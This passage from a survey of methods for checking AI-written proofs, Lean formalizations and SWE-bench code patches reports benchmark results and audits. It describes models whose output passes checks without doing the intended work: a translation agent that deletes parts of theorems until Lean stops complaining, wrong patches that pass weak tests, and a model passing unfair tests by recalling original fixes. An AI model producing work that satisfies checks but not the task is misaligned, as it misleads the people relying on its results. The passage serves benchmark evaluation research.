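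An older benchmark, ProcessBench, also asks for the first wrong step, but it mostly uses problems with a single final answer. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score individual steps, got 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on the same task in *Hard2Verify*. The score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of correct solutions in which the checker finds no error and the percentage of flawed ones in which it identifies the first wrong step. A checker that accepts everything therefore scores 0. Pandit and colleagues note that such step scorers estimate whether a step could lead to the right final answer rather than whether it is valid. The harder problems and subtler mistakes probably contributed to the drop too.

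GPT-5 did best at finding the first error, with a score of 69.7. Weaker checkers accepted nearly every step. GPT-4.1's results, for example, imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps and 86% of wrong ones. More reasoning helped gpt-oss-20B, whose score on individual steps rose from 59.7 at its lowest reasoning setting to 70.9 at its highest. A majority vote over up to 16 runs at the lowest setting made little difference.

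### Pseudo-formalization

A proof's original steps may be hard to check individually because they can rely on definitions or assumptions from many pages earlier. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite the proof as modules before checking it. Each module contains its premises, conclusion and proof in ordinary mathematical language, along with a list of the other modules it uses. Circular dependencies aren't allowed. This keeps some of the structure of a formal proof without translating the proof into Lean.

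A model then checks each module separately, assuming that the conclusions of any other modules used in it are true. Another call to the model, the calibrator, reads all the reported errors and decides which ones matter under the chosen standard. In most tests, the whole process ran up to eight times, and an error found in any run counted.

One proof showed that a set S can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all nonzero members of S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} is a counterexample. The two claims were far apart in the original proof, but the lemma's module put them side by side, and the checker caught the mistake.

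The rewriting model can introduce errors or silently repair the proof. An optional extra pass compares the rewrite with the original and fixes differences. Results were worse without this pass, but still better than those from checking the original proof directly.

On *Hard2Verify*, pseudo-formalization and direct checking both found about 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs with GPT-5.4 mini. Pseudo-formalization's main advantage there was that it wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof.

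Research papers were much harder. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected 109 errors in all. Even after eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of these errors, though pseudo-formalization found more than the other method. Both also reported several other errors per paper, some of which may be real, because the labels cover only mistakes that the authors disclosed.

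The team also used 16 proofs from a second batch of First Proof problems. Referees had identified 24 errors in these proofs. One run of pseudo-formalization with GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors, and 77% of its reports were right. Direct checking found 54%, or about three fewer errors, and 76% of its reports were right. The team kept only proofs on which the referees agreed, so the results provide little evidence about disputed proofs.

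### Strict checking of 21 research-level proofs

Sun's June 2026 study used 11 valid and 10 invalid proofs of problems from the first batch of First Proof. Sun's agent first marks every step "open", then tries to write a fuller version of the same argument. For each step, it lists what comes from the proof, what comes from outside and what is routine. It marks a step "verified" only when every outside result has a proof or a precise source. It marks a step "flawed" only when it can point to a specific false statement or invalid inference, and a second investigation may reopen a flawed step.

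Failing to justify a step therefore doesn't count as finding a flaw. But an unsupported step can still lead the agent to reject the whole proof, which it does after five consecutive attempts without progress.

The agent caught all 10 invalid proofs and passed 8 of the 11 valid ones. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Method | Valid proofs passed (of 11) | Invalid proofs caught (of 10) |
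|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.33 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 |
| Sun's agent | 8 | 10 |

The agent and plain sentence-by-sentence checking each correctly judged 18 proofs. The agent caught one more bad proof but also rejected one more good one.

Two of the three valid proofs it rejected were for the same problem. Both divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix. Specialists normally assume these entries are nonzero, but the stated conditions allowed zeros.

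The sample is too small to establish how reliable the agent is. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate (10 out of 10) extends down to 69%, and the interval for the pass rate (8 out of 11) runs from 39% to 94%. These intervals are probably too narrow, because several proofs share a problem. Running the same proofs three times doesn't enlarge the sample.

Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when simply asked to find flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects that the model's training included public discussions of these problems. If so, this set of proofs can't show whether the more elaborate method is needed.

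### Certifying an answer or declining

Saldivar and Slivinski's system certifies an answer if the reasoning behind it passes every check, and otherwise gives no answer. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) tested the system with open-weight models on GPQA science questions, the 2025 AIME mathematics competition and part of the easier MATH-500 set. The table shows their strongest configuration.

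| Test | First answers that were correct | Attempts certified | Certified answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56.3% | 35.0% | 87.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 48.9% | 21.1% | 94.7% |
| MATH-500 (100 problems) | 96.7% | 86.7% | 98.5% |

The system left 65% of GPQA attempts and 79% of AIME attempts unanswered. Across the 300 GPQA attempts, about 169 of the first answers were right and 131 wrong, while 92 of the certified answers were right and 13 wrong. Getting fewer right answers in exchange for fewer wrong ones is worthwhile if wrong answers do enough harm. The AIME figure is based on only 19 certified answers.

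Few of the unanswered attempts can be attributed to judges finding faults. Of the 195 on GPQA, 112 failed to finish. The other 83 counted as declines, but a decline can also mean that the system failed to write the reasoning in the required form. In a separate test of another configuration, 67 of 88 completed attempts ended without any judge seeing a proof.

A much simpler way to select answers is to ask the model the same question several times and take the most frequent answer. Gupta and colleagues generated eight answers per GPQA question, which used about as many output tokens as the verifier. To be as selective as the verifier, they kept an answer only when all eight matched. This happened on 35 of the 100 questions, and 29 of those answers (82.9%) were right. The verifier was 4.8 points more accurate, but the 95% interval ran from −8.2 to 18.5, so there may be no real difference, or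 voting may be better. With 30 responses per question, they ignored responses that gave no answer and required the rest to agree. This reached 92.7% accuracy on 41 questions but used 1.57 times as many total tokens as the verifier.

Unlike voting, the verifier produces a written argument that someone can inspect. Gupta and colleagues checked the quality of these arguments by having two outside models audit the certified GPQA answers without the answer key. Only one model audited all 105 answers. The auditors accepted 61% to 68% of the arguments, depending on how the team combined their verdicts. The model that audited every answer rejected 34 arguments, citing an unsupported step in 20 and an incorrect step in 14. The final answer was right in 25 of those 34 cases.

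The auditors saw shortened versions of the arguments, so some of the gaps they found may not exist in the originals. Gupta and colleagues suggest translating some of the arguments into Lean to test the reasoning independently.

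## Checking that a formal theorem says what was meant

Once someone has translated an argument into Lean, nobody has to judge its steps by eye. According to Lean's reference manual, users prove a theorem with commands called tactics, which build a complete record of the reasoning for the kernel to check. If the kernel accepts that record, the formal statement follows from Lean's basic rules and the definitions it uses.

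Even a valid proof doesn't establish that the formal statement matches the original problem. Researchers call this match faithfulness, and the same question arises about a program's specification. Faithfulness depends on the statement's wording and on the definitions it uses, many of which come from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Weaknesses in the software around Lean's kernel can also let an evaluation count a proof that the kernel never properly checked, so evaluators need patched versions and an independent checker.

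### How a theorem changes in translation

In a problem from the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad, every two of 997 points in a plane are joined by a segment whose midpoint is coloured red, and the task is to show that there are at least 1,991 red points. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes an early Lean version that did not require the 997 points to be different. If they all coincide, there is only one red point, so the formal theorem is false and no model could prove it. The early version also paired each point with itself, and so counted all the original points as red. The corrected version fixes both errors. If it had only required the points to be different, the theorem would have been true but weaker than the original.

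Lean's arithmetic can also change what a theorem means. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero in Lean, so 2 − 3 is 0. A problem in FormalMath, a large benchmark, defines M as the numbers of the form a² + 1 and N as the numbers of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. Since b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, N contains everything in M and also the number 1. The Lean version used natural numbers throughout, so the subtraction in b² − 4b + 5 stops at zero.

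| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b² − 4b + 5 as intended | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| The same formula in Lean's natural numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

N no longer contains 1 or 2, but M still contains 2, so the claim that M lies inside N is now false. N lies inside M instead. Using integers would fix this.

Lean has other, similar conventions. For example, dividing by zero gives zero, and the "inverse" of a non-invertible matrix is the zero matrix. A reader who knows the mathematics but not these conventions could easily approve a faulty statement.

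Missing conditions seem especially common. *MathlibLemma* (2026) examined lemmas that models had written directly in Lean. Of the 31 faulty ones, 25 lacked a condition or were otherwise underspecified, and only five were false as stated.

A model can't get credit for proving a false statement, but it can for proving one that is too weak. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount how an AI system called Aristotle solved a weaker version of a problem than the mathematician Paul Erdős had intended. Nobody noticed the mistranslation until the system found a trivial proof.

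### Proving that two statements are equivalent

The simplest check is to compile the statement. This catches misspelt names and expressions that make no sense, such as adding a number to a set, but both faulty theorems above would still compile.

If there is a trusted reference translation, Lean can compare a new translation with it. BEq, which *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025) uses as a baseline, tries to prove each statement from the other and accepts the new translation only if both attempts succeed. It can therefore recognise a correct translation that looks quite different from the reference.

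A failed attempt to prove two statements equivalent doesn't show that they differ, because the search may have missed a proof. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) introduced a stronger version, BEq+, which raised recall on a set of human-labelled pairs from 30.9% to 48.3%. BEq+ still rejected more than half of the correct translations.

A successful proof of equivalence can also mislead, because any two provable theorems are logically equivalent, even if they have nothing to do with each other. For example, "there are infinitely many primes" and "√2 is irrational" each imply the other because both are provable. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (2026) found that BEq+ accepted 94% to 96% of such unrelated but equivalent pairs. The paper's own method, which also requires the parts of the two statements to play corresponding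 roles, accepted none of them. It can also return "inconclusive" when it finds no proof either way. Real translations are seldom unrelated to the original, so BEq+ should make this mistake much less often in normal use.

### Testing what follows from a statement

*SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests a formal translation of a theorem against several smaller theorems, much as programmers often test code on several cases instead of comparing it with a reference program. For each problem, experts and a model prepare these smaller theorems, called shadows, which together are equivalent to the reference theorem. The translation must imply every shadow (the forward checks), and the shadows together must imply the translation (the backward check).

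Suppose the intended theorem is that every continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 is bounded and reaches a maximum. Two simpler statements follow from it, one that every such function is bounded and the other that every such function reaches a maximum.

| Hypothetical translation | Implies "bounded" | Implies "reaches a maximum" | Follows from the shadows |
|---|---|---|---|
| States both conclusions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
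| Leaves out the maximum | Yes | No | Yes |
| Covers only differentiable functions | No | No | Yes |
| Adds that the function is uniformly continuous | Yes | Yes | No |

All of these are true theorems, so a strong enough prover could derive any of them from any other. ShadowBench mostly uses proofs written in advance instead of searching for new ones, and 77.1% of them need only one command. This probably limits the problem but doesn't remove it in principle.

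The benchmark has 178 problems, from postgraduate to research level, and a system must write both the formal statement and its proof. The best system, Claude Code running Opus 4.8 with extra search and compilation tools, produced 110 outputs that compiled. Only 20 of them, 11.2% of all the problems, passed every check. Another 20 passed only the backward check, which suggests they were too weak, for example because they left out a conclusion. Five passed only the forward checks, and 65 passed neither set.

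For six other configurations, two experts judged the outputs that compiled, and Han and colleagues compared each automatic check with the experts' verdicts. The reported rates imply 242 such outputs, of which the experts found 43 faithful. The team also ran a test on ProofNet, a benchmark of shorter undergraduate theorems, using translations by Llama 3.1 8B.

| Check | Precision, ShadowBench | Recall, ShadowBench | Precision, ProofNet | Recall, ProofNet |
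|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 18% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Three judges, three votes each | 24% | 9% | 87% | 89% |
| BEq+ | 40% | 19% | 89% | 65% |
| Forward and backward checks | 100% | 93% | 100% | 100% |

Compilation has perfect recall here only because the experts reviewed only outputs that compiled. The judges accepted just 4 of the 43 faithful outputs on ShadowBench. Han and colleagues attribute BEq+'s low precision to extra definitions that the system wrote along the way, which BEq+ ignores because it compares only the final theorem. ShadowBench solutions have 4.5 such additions on average, while ProofNet's have none. The length and complexity of the ShadowBench outputs may also have contributed to the judges' errors.

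The checks can only be as good as the reference statements. The team withdrew one ShadowBench problem after finding an error in its reference, and it excluded 31% of ProofNet because those references had known faults. Preparing the shadows takes about ten minutes per problem, including the model's drafting time. The same shadows can then test any number of systems, as long as the systems' developers can't see them.

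### Counterexamples and impossible hypotheses

Some faults can be found without any reference, by proving in Lean that the formal statement is false. *Maestro* (2026), a system that writes formal proofs, disproved 22 benchmark statements in this way. One came from a competition problem about an infinite series f, which asks for a proof that f(1/2) is irrational. The formal version contained `f 1/2`, which Lean parses as f(1) divided by 2. The series for f(1) diverges, and Lean assigns the value 0 to a divergent sum, so the whole expression equals 0, which is rational.

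Most of the 22 statements had translation errors, but one was already wrong in the research paper it came from. A counterexample shows that the formal statement is false, but someone still has to find where the mistake began.

Contradictory hypotheses make a formal theorem trivial to prove, because anything follows from a contradiction. One olympiad problem concerns an infinite word with minimal period N. Its translator wrote that no number smaller than N is a period, but 0 is smaller than N, and shifting a word by 0 places always leaves it unchanged. No word satisfies this hypothesis, so a model could prove the theorem without doing any of the intended mathematics. A checker can detect such cases by trying to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses alone.

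Searching for a counterexample or a contradiction cannot detect that a formal statement differs from the original if the statement is true and consistent. A 1983 olympiad problem requires a proof of an inequality about triangles and the cases where the two sides are equal. Several Lean versions include only the inequality. Neither search would detect the missing equality cases, because these versions have no counterexample and no contradiction.

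### What two judges accepted

A judge can compare a translation directly with the original text, so it can detect a missing question without a reference. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliable this is on 227 statements from four open university textbooks. Its translation agent, built on GPT-5.2, could request a draft from a specialised model, look up definitions and read Lean's error messages. The study accepted a translation if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10.

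Of the agent's 227 translations, 198 compiled and 131 were accepted. Three reviewers who didn't know the judges' grades examined the 67 that compiled but were rejected. By majority, they found real errors in 54 and considered the other 13 faithful. One expert reviewed a random sample of the accepted translations and found 67 of 70 faithful, a precision of 95.7%.

These results are enough to estimate how many translations were really faithful:

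- accepted and faithful: 131 × 0.957 ≈ 125
- rejected but faithful: 13
- total: 138 of 227, or about 61%

The compile rate of 87.2% was therefore far above the estimated faithfulness rate, and the acceptance rate of 57.7% was slightly below it. The 95% confidence interval for the precision is 88.1% to 98.5%, which puts the estimated faithfulness rate between 57% and 63%.

That range doesn't account for mistakes by the reviewers, who often disagreed. One considered 22 of the 67 rejected translations faithful, while another accepted only 8 of the 62 they scored. Lean later showed that at least two of the 13 "faithful" translations were wrong. One of them left out the condition a ≤ b, without which the statement was false. Counting those two as errors would lower the estimate to about 60%.

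The second judge, Gemini, changed little, since it accepted 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted across all the systems and settings in the study. The pair still agreed with the human majority more often than LeanScorer, an earlier judge-based method, on translations by Aristotle (54 of 59 cases, compared with 45).

Zhang and colleagues also used BEq to compare accepted translations with translations of the same statement that the expert had confirmed. BEq proved equivalence for all 46 pairs written in essentially the same way, but for only 67 of the 137 pairs written differently. Most of the remaining 70 are probably equivalent too, because the judges accepted translations with high precision.

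Lean's error messages helped the agent produce more faithful translations, but they also caused many of its unfaithful ones. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 45. With error messages as its only tool, it produced 203 that compiled, and the judges accepted 127, so the number that compiled but failed the judges rose from 9 to 76. A model that keeps editing until the errors disappear can remove part of the theorem. In the settings with error messages, the judges accepted 82.9% of translations that took one or two steps, but only 11.5% of those that took 19 or more.

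Other judges may be less precise. In *FormalEvolve*, Lu, Wang and Liu (2026) checked 50 of their system's translations that a different judge had accepted. They found 42 faithful, 5 partly faithful and 3 seriously wrong. They also checked 161 theorems with accepted translations and complete proofs, and found 33 seriously wrong. This share may be higher partly because provers succeed more often on statements that a bad translation has made too easy.

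Some systems have a model translate the formal statement back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original informal statement. *SemantEq* (2026) notes that one model judging this way disagreed considerably with manual review.

### Missing context

A statement taken out of its textbook can be ambiguous. In one linear algebra book, **F** stands for either the real or the complex numbers, and the book explains this long before the exercises that rely on it. ProofNet's translation of one exercise covered only the complex numbers. Experts who later reviewed the benchmark counted this as an error, but a reader couldn't have detected it from the exercise alone.

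*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 85 statements without the context needed to decide whether their translations were faithful. GPT-6 Astra correctly withheld a verdict in only 28.2% of cases. It judged 96.9% of cases correctly when given context that made the translation faithful, and all of them when given context that made it unfaithful. A judge therefore needs the source's definitions and conventions as well as the sentence to be translated.

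Even with the full context, a judge can reach the correct verdict without finding every defect. In a larger test, GPT-6 Astra's verdicts had a balanced accuracy of 93.1% (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful translations). But it identified every defect in only 34.3% of the faulty translations, and in 4.5% of those with at least two defects. Someone who corrected only the defects it listed would often still have an unfaithful theorem.

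### When the judge is weaker than the translator

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both newer than GPT-5.2, translate the same 227 statements without tools. GPT-6 Astra produced translations that compiled for 94.3% of the statements, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 96.0%. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted translations for 83.3% of the 227 statements from each model and rejected 54 compiling translations in total.

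Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed these 54 rejections. They classified only 4 as translation errors and attributed 32 to errors by the judge, 11 to defects in the textbook statements and 7 to both. In one case, GPT-5.2 had judged a product of two permutations to be the inverse of the one required, but a check in Lean showed that the product was right.

This review is limited because Opus 5.5 was reviewing some of its own work, and because the same procedure missed about one error in six on translations with human labels. Lean supplies some independent evidence, though. It proved the two translations equivalent in nine pairs where GPT-5.2 had accepted one model's translation and rejected the other's. In one of these pairs the translations were identical, and GPT-5.2 had scored them 10 and 2.

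A judge's rejections become less informative as translators improve, even if the judge itself stays the same:

share of rejections that are real errors = e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

Here e is the share of translations that compile but are wrong, out of all that compile, m is the share of wrong translations that the judge accepts, and f is the share of faithful translations that it rejects. The table shows 1,000 translations that compile, with m and f both at 10%.

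| Translations that are wrong | Wrong ones rejected | Faithful ones rejected | Rejections that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

This judge would give a perfect translator a score of 90% and one that is right 70% of the time a score of 66%. The ranking is correct, but the gap shrinks from 30 points to 24. An outdated judge can therefore underrate the best systems and make progress look slower than it is. The ranking could also change if the judge more often rejects a new model's correct statements because they are written in unfamiliar ways.

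The two newer models' real scores are probably well above 83.3%, but the team didn't review the models' accepted translations, so the exact scores are unknown. Giving GPT-5.2 the relevant Mathlib definitions barely changed its verdicts. Counting a rejection only if Claude Sonnet 5 also rejected the translation still caught all four translation errors and removed 20 of the 49 other rejections that Sonnet graded. Most of the remaining rejections were still not translation errors.

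### Faults in published benchmarks

Many provers are tested on formal statements that other people or models wrote years earlier. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five widely used Lean benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. The checks produced 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, Lean certified a defect, such as a counterexample or contradictory hypotheses.

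Neither number is an error rate. The audit covered 13 versions of the five benchmarks, including seven of miniF2F, so it could count the same fault several times. One statement can also trigger several warnings, and many warnings are harmless, such as those that flag a possible division by zero when another condition rules it out. Half of the certified defects (199) come from ProverBench and concern axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, rather than mistranslated theorems. But the real number of faults could be higher, because the automatic checks can't detect a missing condition or a dropped question if the resulting statement is still true.

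Models can look for those faults, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems chosen from known cases, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the labelled errors, but only 24% of its reports were right. Its reports may be good enough for choosing which statements an expert should read first.

Faults in formal statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with certified defects and tested two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, which were unprovable, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Other statements were too weak, and correcting those in ProofNet lowered the provers' scores. The two kinds of fault can partly cancel out within one benchmark, so a plausible overall score is not evidence that its statements are faithful.

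## Judging code that passes or fails its tests

People can check a program by running it, without first translating it into a formal statement. But someone still has to choose the inputs and the expected outputs. Tests that check too little accept wrong programs, while correct programs can fail if the tests require details that nobody asked for. Researchers have studied both errors most closely in SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark in which models fix real problems in open-source software.

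### How SWE-bench grades a patch

On GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code, users report a bug or request a feature by opening an issue. A developer then proposes a set of edits, called a patch, often with new tests to show that it works. SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks built from issues that developers resolved this way in 12 Python projects.

1. The model receives the text of the issue and a copy of the project from just before the fix. It doesn't see the tests that will grade its work.
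2. The model edits the code, and the grader saves the changes as a patch.
3. The grader adds the tests from the developers' own fix and runs two groups of them. Tests for the fix fail on the old code and pass once the issue is resolved. Regression tests pass both before and after the fix, so a failure means that the patch has broken something that used to work.
4. The task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes.

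The developers' patch is the reference. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) calls a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instructions passes and every other solution fails. This is a demanding standard for tests that developers wrote to check one particular patch.

Two later versions of SWE-bench were meant to improve the tasks. For SWE-bench Verified (2024), OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 of the original tasks, with three people on each, and kept 500. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages. Its tasks often require changes to several files, and they come with written requirements as well as a description of the problem.

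### Wrong patches that pass

Weak tests were a known problem long before language models. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a re-examination of early repair programs whose patches had passed their tests but violated the intended behaviour. In one setup, the program under repair was the PHP interpreter, and judging its tests relied partly on the patched interpreter itself.

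SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed as part of their fix, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something that other files test. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran the rest of the developers' tests on 877 passing patches that three AI tools had produced for SWE-bench Verified. They found that 68 of the patches (7.8%) broke existing behaviour.

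The team then built PatchDiff, a tool that looks for faults the developers' tests miss. It finds functions that depend on the changed code and has GPT-4o mini write tests that pass with either the model's patch or the reference patch, but not both. It runs each test 20 times with each patch to discard tests that give inconsistent results. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the patches.

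One of these concerned SymPy, an algebra library. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating the point (1, 2) raised the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", although neither coordinate is imaginary. The reference patch corrected the faulty check. The model's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the error but also let through points that do have imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff's test included such a point, which the original tests lacked.

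A patch that behaves differently from the reference isn't necessarily wrong, though. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 such patches and found 22 wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issue didn't specify the behaviour in question. For example, one issue in the plotting library Matplotlib reported an error when saving a figure to a file, but didn't specify whether a reloaded figure should keep its link to the canvas it was drawn on. The model's fix lost that link, while the reference kept it available.

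If the remaining patches are wrong at the same rate as those in the sample, about 11% of all 877 patches are wrong, which inflates the tools' scores by roughly 6 percentage points. Counting every undecided patch as wrong would raise the 11% to about 31%. The effect on the tools' ranking also depends on how strictly one judges the patches.

| Tool | Reported score | After running all developer tests | After removing every patch that behaved differently |
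|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 62.2% | 57.0% | 44.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 60.2% | 55.6% | 40.8% |
| OpenHands | 53.0% | 49.2% | 38.6% |

In the last column, LearnByInteract's lead over OpenHands shrinks from 7.2 points to 2.2. Wang and colleagues consider this a reason for concern about the benchmark, but the column also excludes patches that are correct or undecided. Removing only the patches that failed a developer's test leaves a lead of 6.4 points.

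In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for all of SWE-bench Verified and applied them to the 30 highest-ranked systems. In the first stage, GPT-5 writes new tests for the issue, loosens any that depend on details of the reference patch, and adds tests for affected lines that no test has run yet. In the second, it writes patches that are subtly wrong but pass the original tests. Three model votes decide whether each patch differs in meaning from the reference. GPT-5 then writes tests to catch the wrong patches that still pass, and loosens any test that rejects an equivalent one.

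The second stage mattered more. Without either stage, the tests exposed at least one wrong patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Covering the unused lines raised this to 198, and using deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251. Wu and colleagues point out that a test can run a line of code without checking what the line does, which would explain why covering more lines helped so little.

The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed before, or 19.8%. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place, and the second-place system moved up to first with 65.4%. However, only 2.4 points had separated the top five before the new tests, so small changes in score could reorder them.

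Stronger tests can be too strict. In a manual review of the results, Yu and colleagues found 53 tasks in which the new tests required something specific to the reference, and they corrected those tests. Excluding these tasks leaves 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%. The researchers describe the 53 tasks as a 10.6% false-negative rate, but that is the share of tasks with an overly strict test, not the share of correct patches that the tests rejected.

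Some of the remaining rejections are also debatable. One issue was a request to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The new method accepts only text, and the reference patch converts the password to text first. Yu and colleagues added a test with a password that isn't text, and 25 patches failed it. A careful programmer would probably have handled this case, but the request covered only the change of method. Wang and colleagues might have classed such a patch as undecided.

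This difference in standards could explain much of the gap between the two estimates of wrong patches, 11% and 15–20%, though the systems tested also differed. Formal verification gives a higher figure. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) found that a quarter of Claude Opus 4.8's test-passing patches violated the formal specification on at least one input.

Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. On 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the stronger tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

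### Correct patches that fail

One task in SWE-bench Verified, pylint-4551, concerns a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. In the issue, a user reports that the tool ignores type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds, and asks for them to appear in the diagram. The developers' fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention, and their test file begins by importing it. A model can make the diagrams show type hints as requested, but unless it also defines a function with that name, the import fails and the tests in that file can't run.

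This example comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, as in the pylint case. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't mention. For example, one SymPy task describes a single issue, but its tests cover all three issues that the developers' patch fixed. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

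The 138 audited tasks were among the most likely to be flawed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of all 500. The true share could be higher, since the audit left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved more reliably. Few of those are likely to have tests that reject most correct solutions, because o3 kept passing them, but some could have weak tests. *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group Epoch AI's record of results on the benchmark, now carries the label "Flawed". Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%.

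A model can sometimes pass an unfair test by remembering the original fix. One Django task requires a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes that a later version had introduced this parameter, so it added it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Overly strict tests therefore lower scores and also favour models that have seen the project's later code in training.

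OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Later that year, it audited SWE-Bench Pro in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then ran tests and read the code for these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

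The two reviews differed most on weak tests. This was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents. Neither figure measures how common weak tests are overall, because both reviews covered only tasks that the filter had flagged.

Dan and colleagues then repaired SWE-Bench Pro. They changed 391 tasks individually and removed 89, which together make up 66% of the benchmark.

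| Defect | Tasks repaired | Tasks removed | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions never state | 119 | 22 | Rejects correct patches |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Rejects correct patches |
| Faulty grading program or environment | 228 | 19 | Rejects correct patches |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 | Makes the task too easy |
| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 | Accepts wrong patches |
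| Other | 15 | 6 | Varies |

The 66% is far higher than OpenAI's estimate, and more than half of it comes from the third row, where most of the repairs adjusted the files that run the tests. Without that row and the last one, 212 tasks remain, or 29%. That is close to OpenAI's estimate, though the two teams sorted defects differently and may not have picked the same tasks.

The repaired instructions had to state every behaviour that the hidden tests check, without explaining how the reference solution produces it. In one task, the original instructions were to use the name of an application's folder when no other name was available. Two models did this and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". The repaired instructions include removing the ending. To check each repair, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task or the reference solution attempted the task from the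 new text alone. The team kept the repair only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests.

This check is good at finding tests that are too strict, but it can't show that the tests catch every wrong patch. Engineers mostly removed tasks whose tests they knew to be weak, and wrote almost no new tests. In one of the removed tasks, a new storage layer passed even if it never stored anything. Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on the 642 tasks that remain. The team had looked for faulty tasks by examining the failures of two models, including Opus 5, which may have raised its score slightly.

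Unstated requirements seem to change scores more than rankings. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, examined 98 stages of software development that another benchmark grades with the projects' own tests. In 25 of them, a test depended on a name or file path that the model could not infer. The parts of a project with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, against 48.4% for comparable parts without one. Removing the affected tests left the ranking largely intact but shifted scores within individual projects. Ding also found that this problem affects a third or more of the tasks in benchmarks whose descriptions come from release notes or model-written summaries, but is almost absent where people have screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests.

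### What maintainers would merge

A patch can do what the issue asks and still be one that the project wouldn't want. In a March 2026 study, four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, the people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks, along with 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. The researchers didn't tell them which patches came from models. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches.

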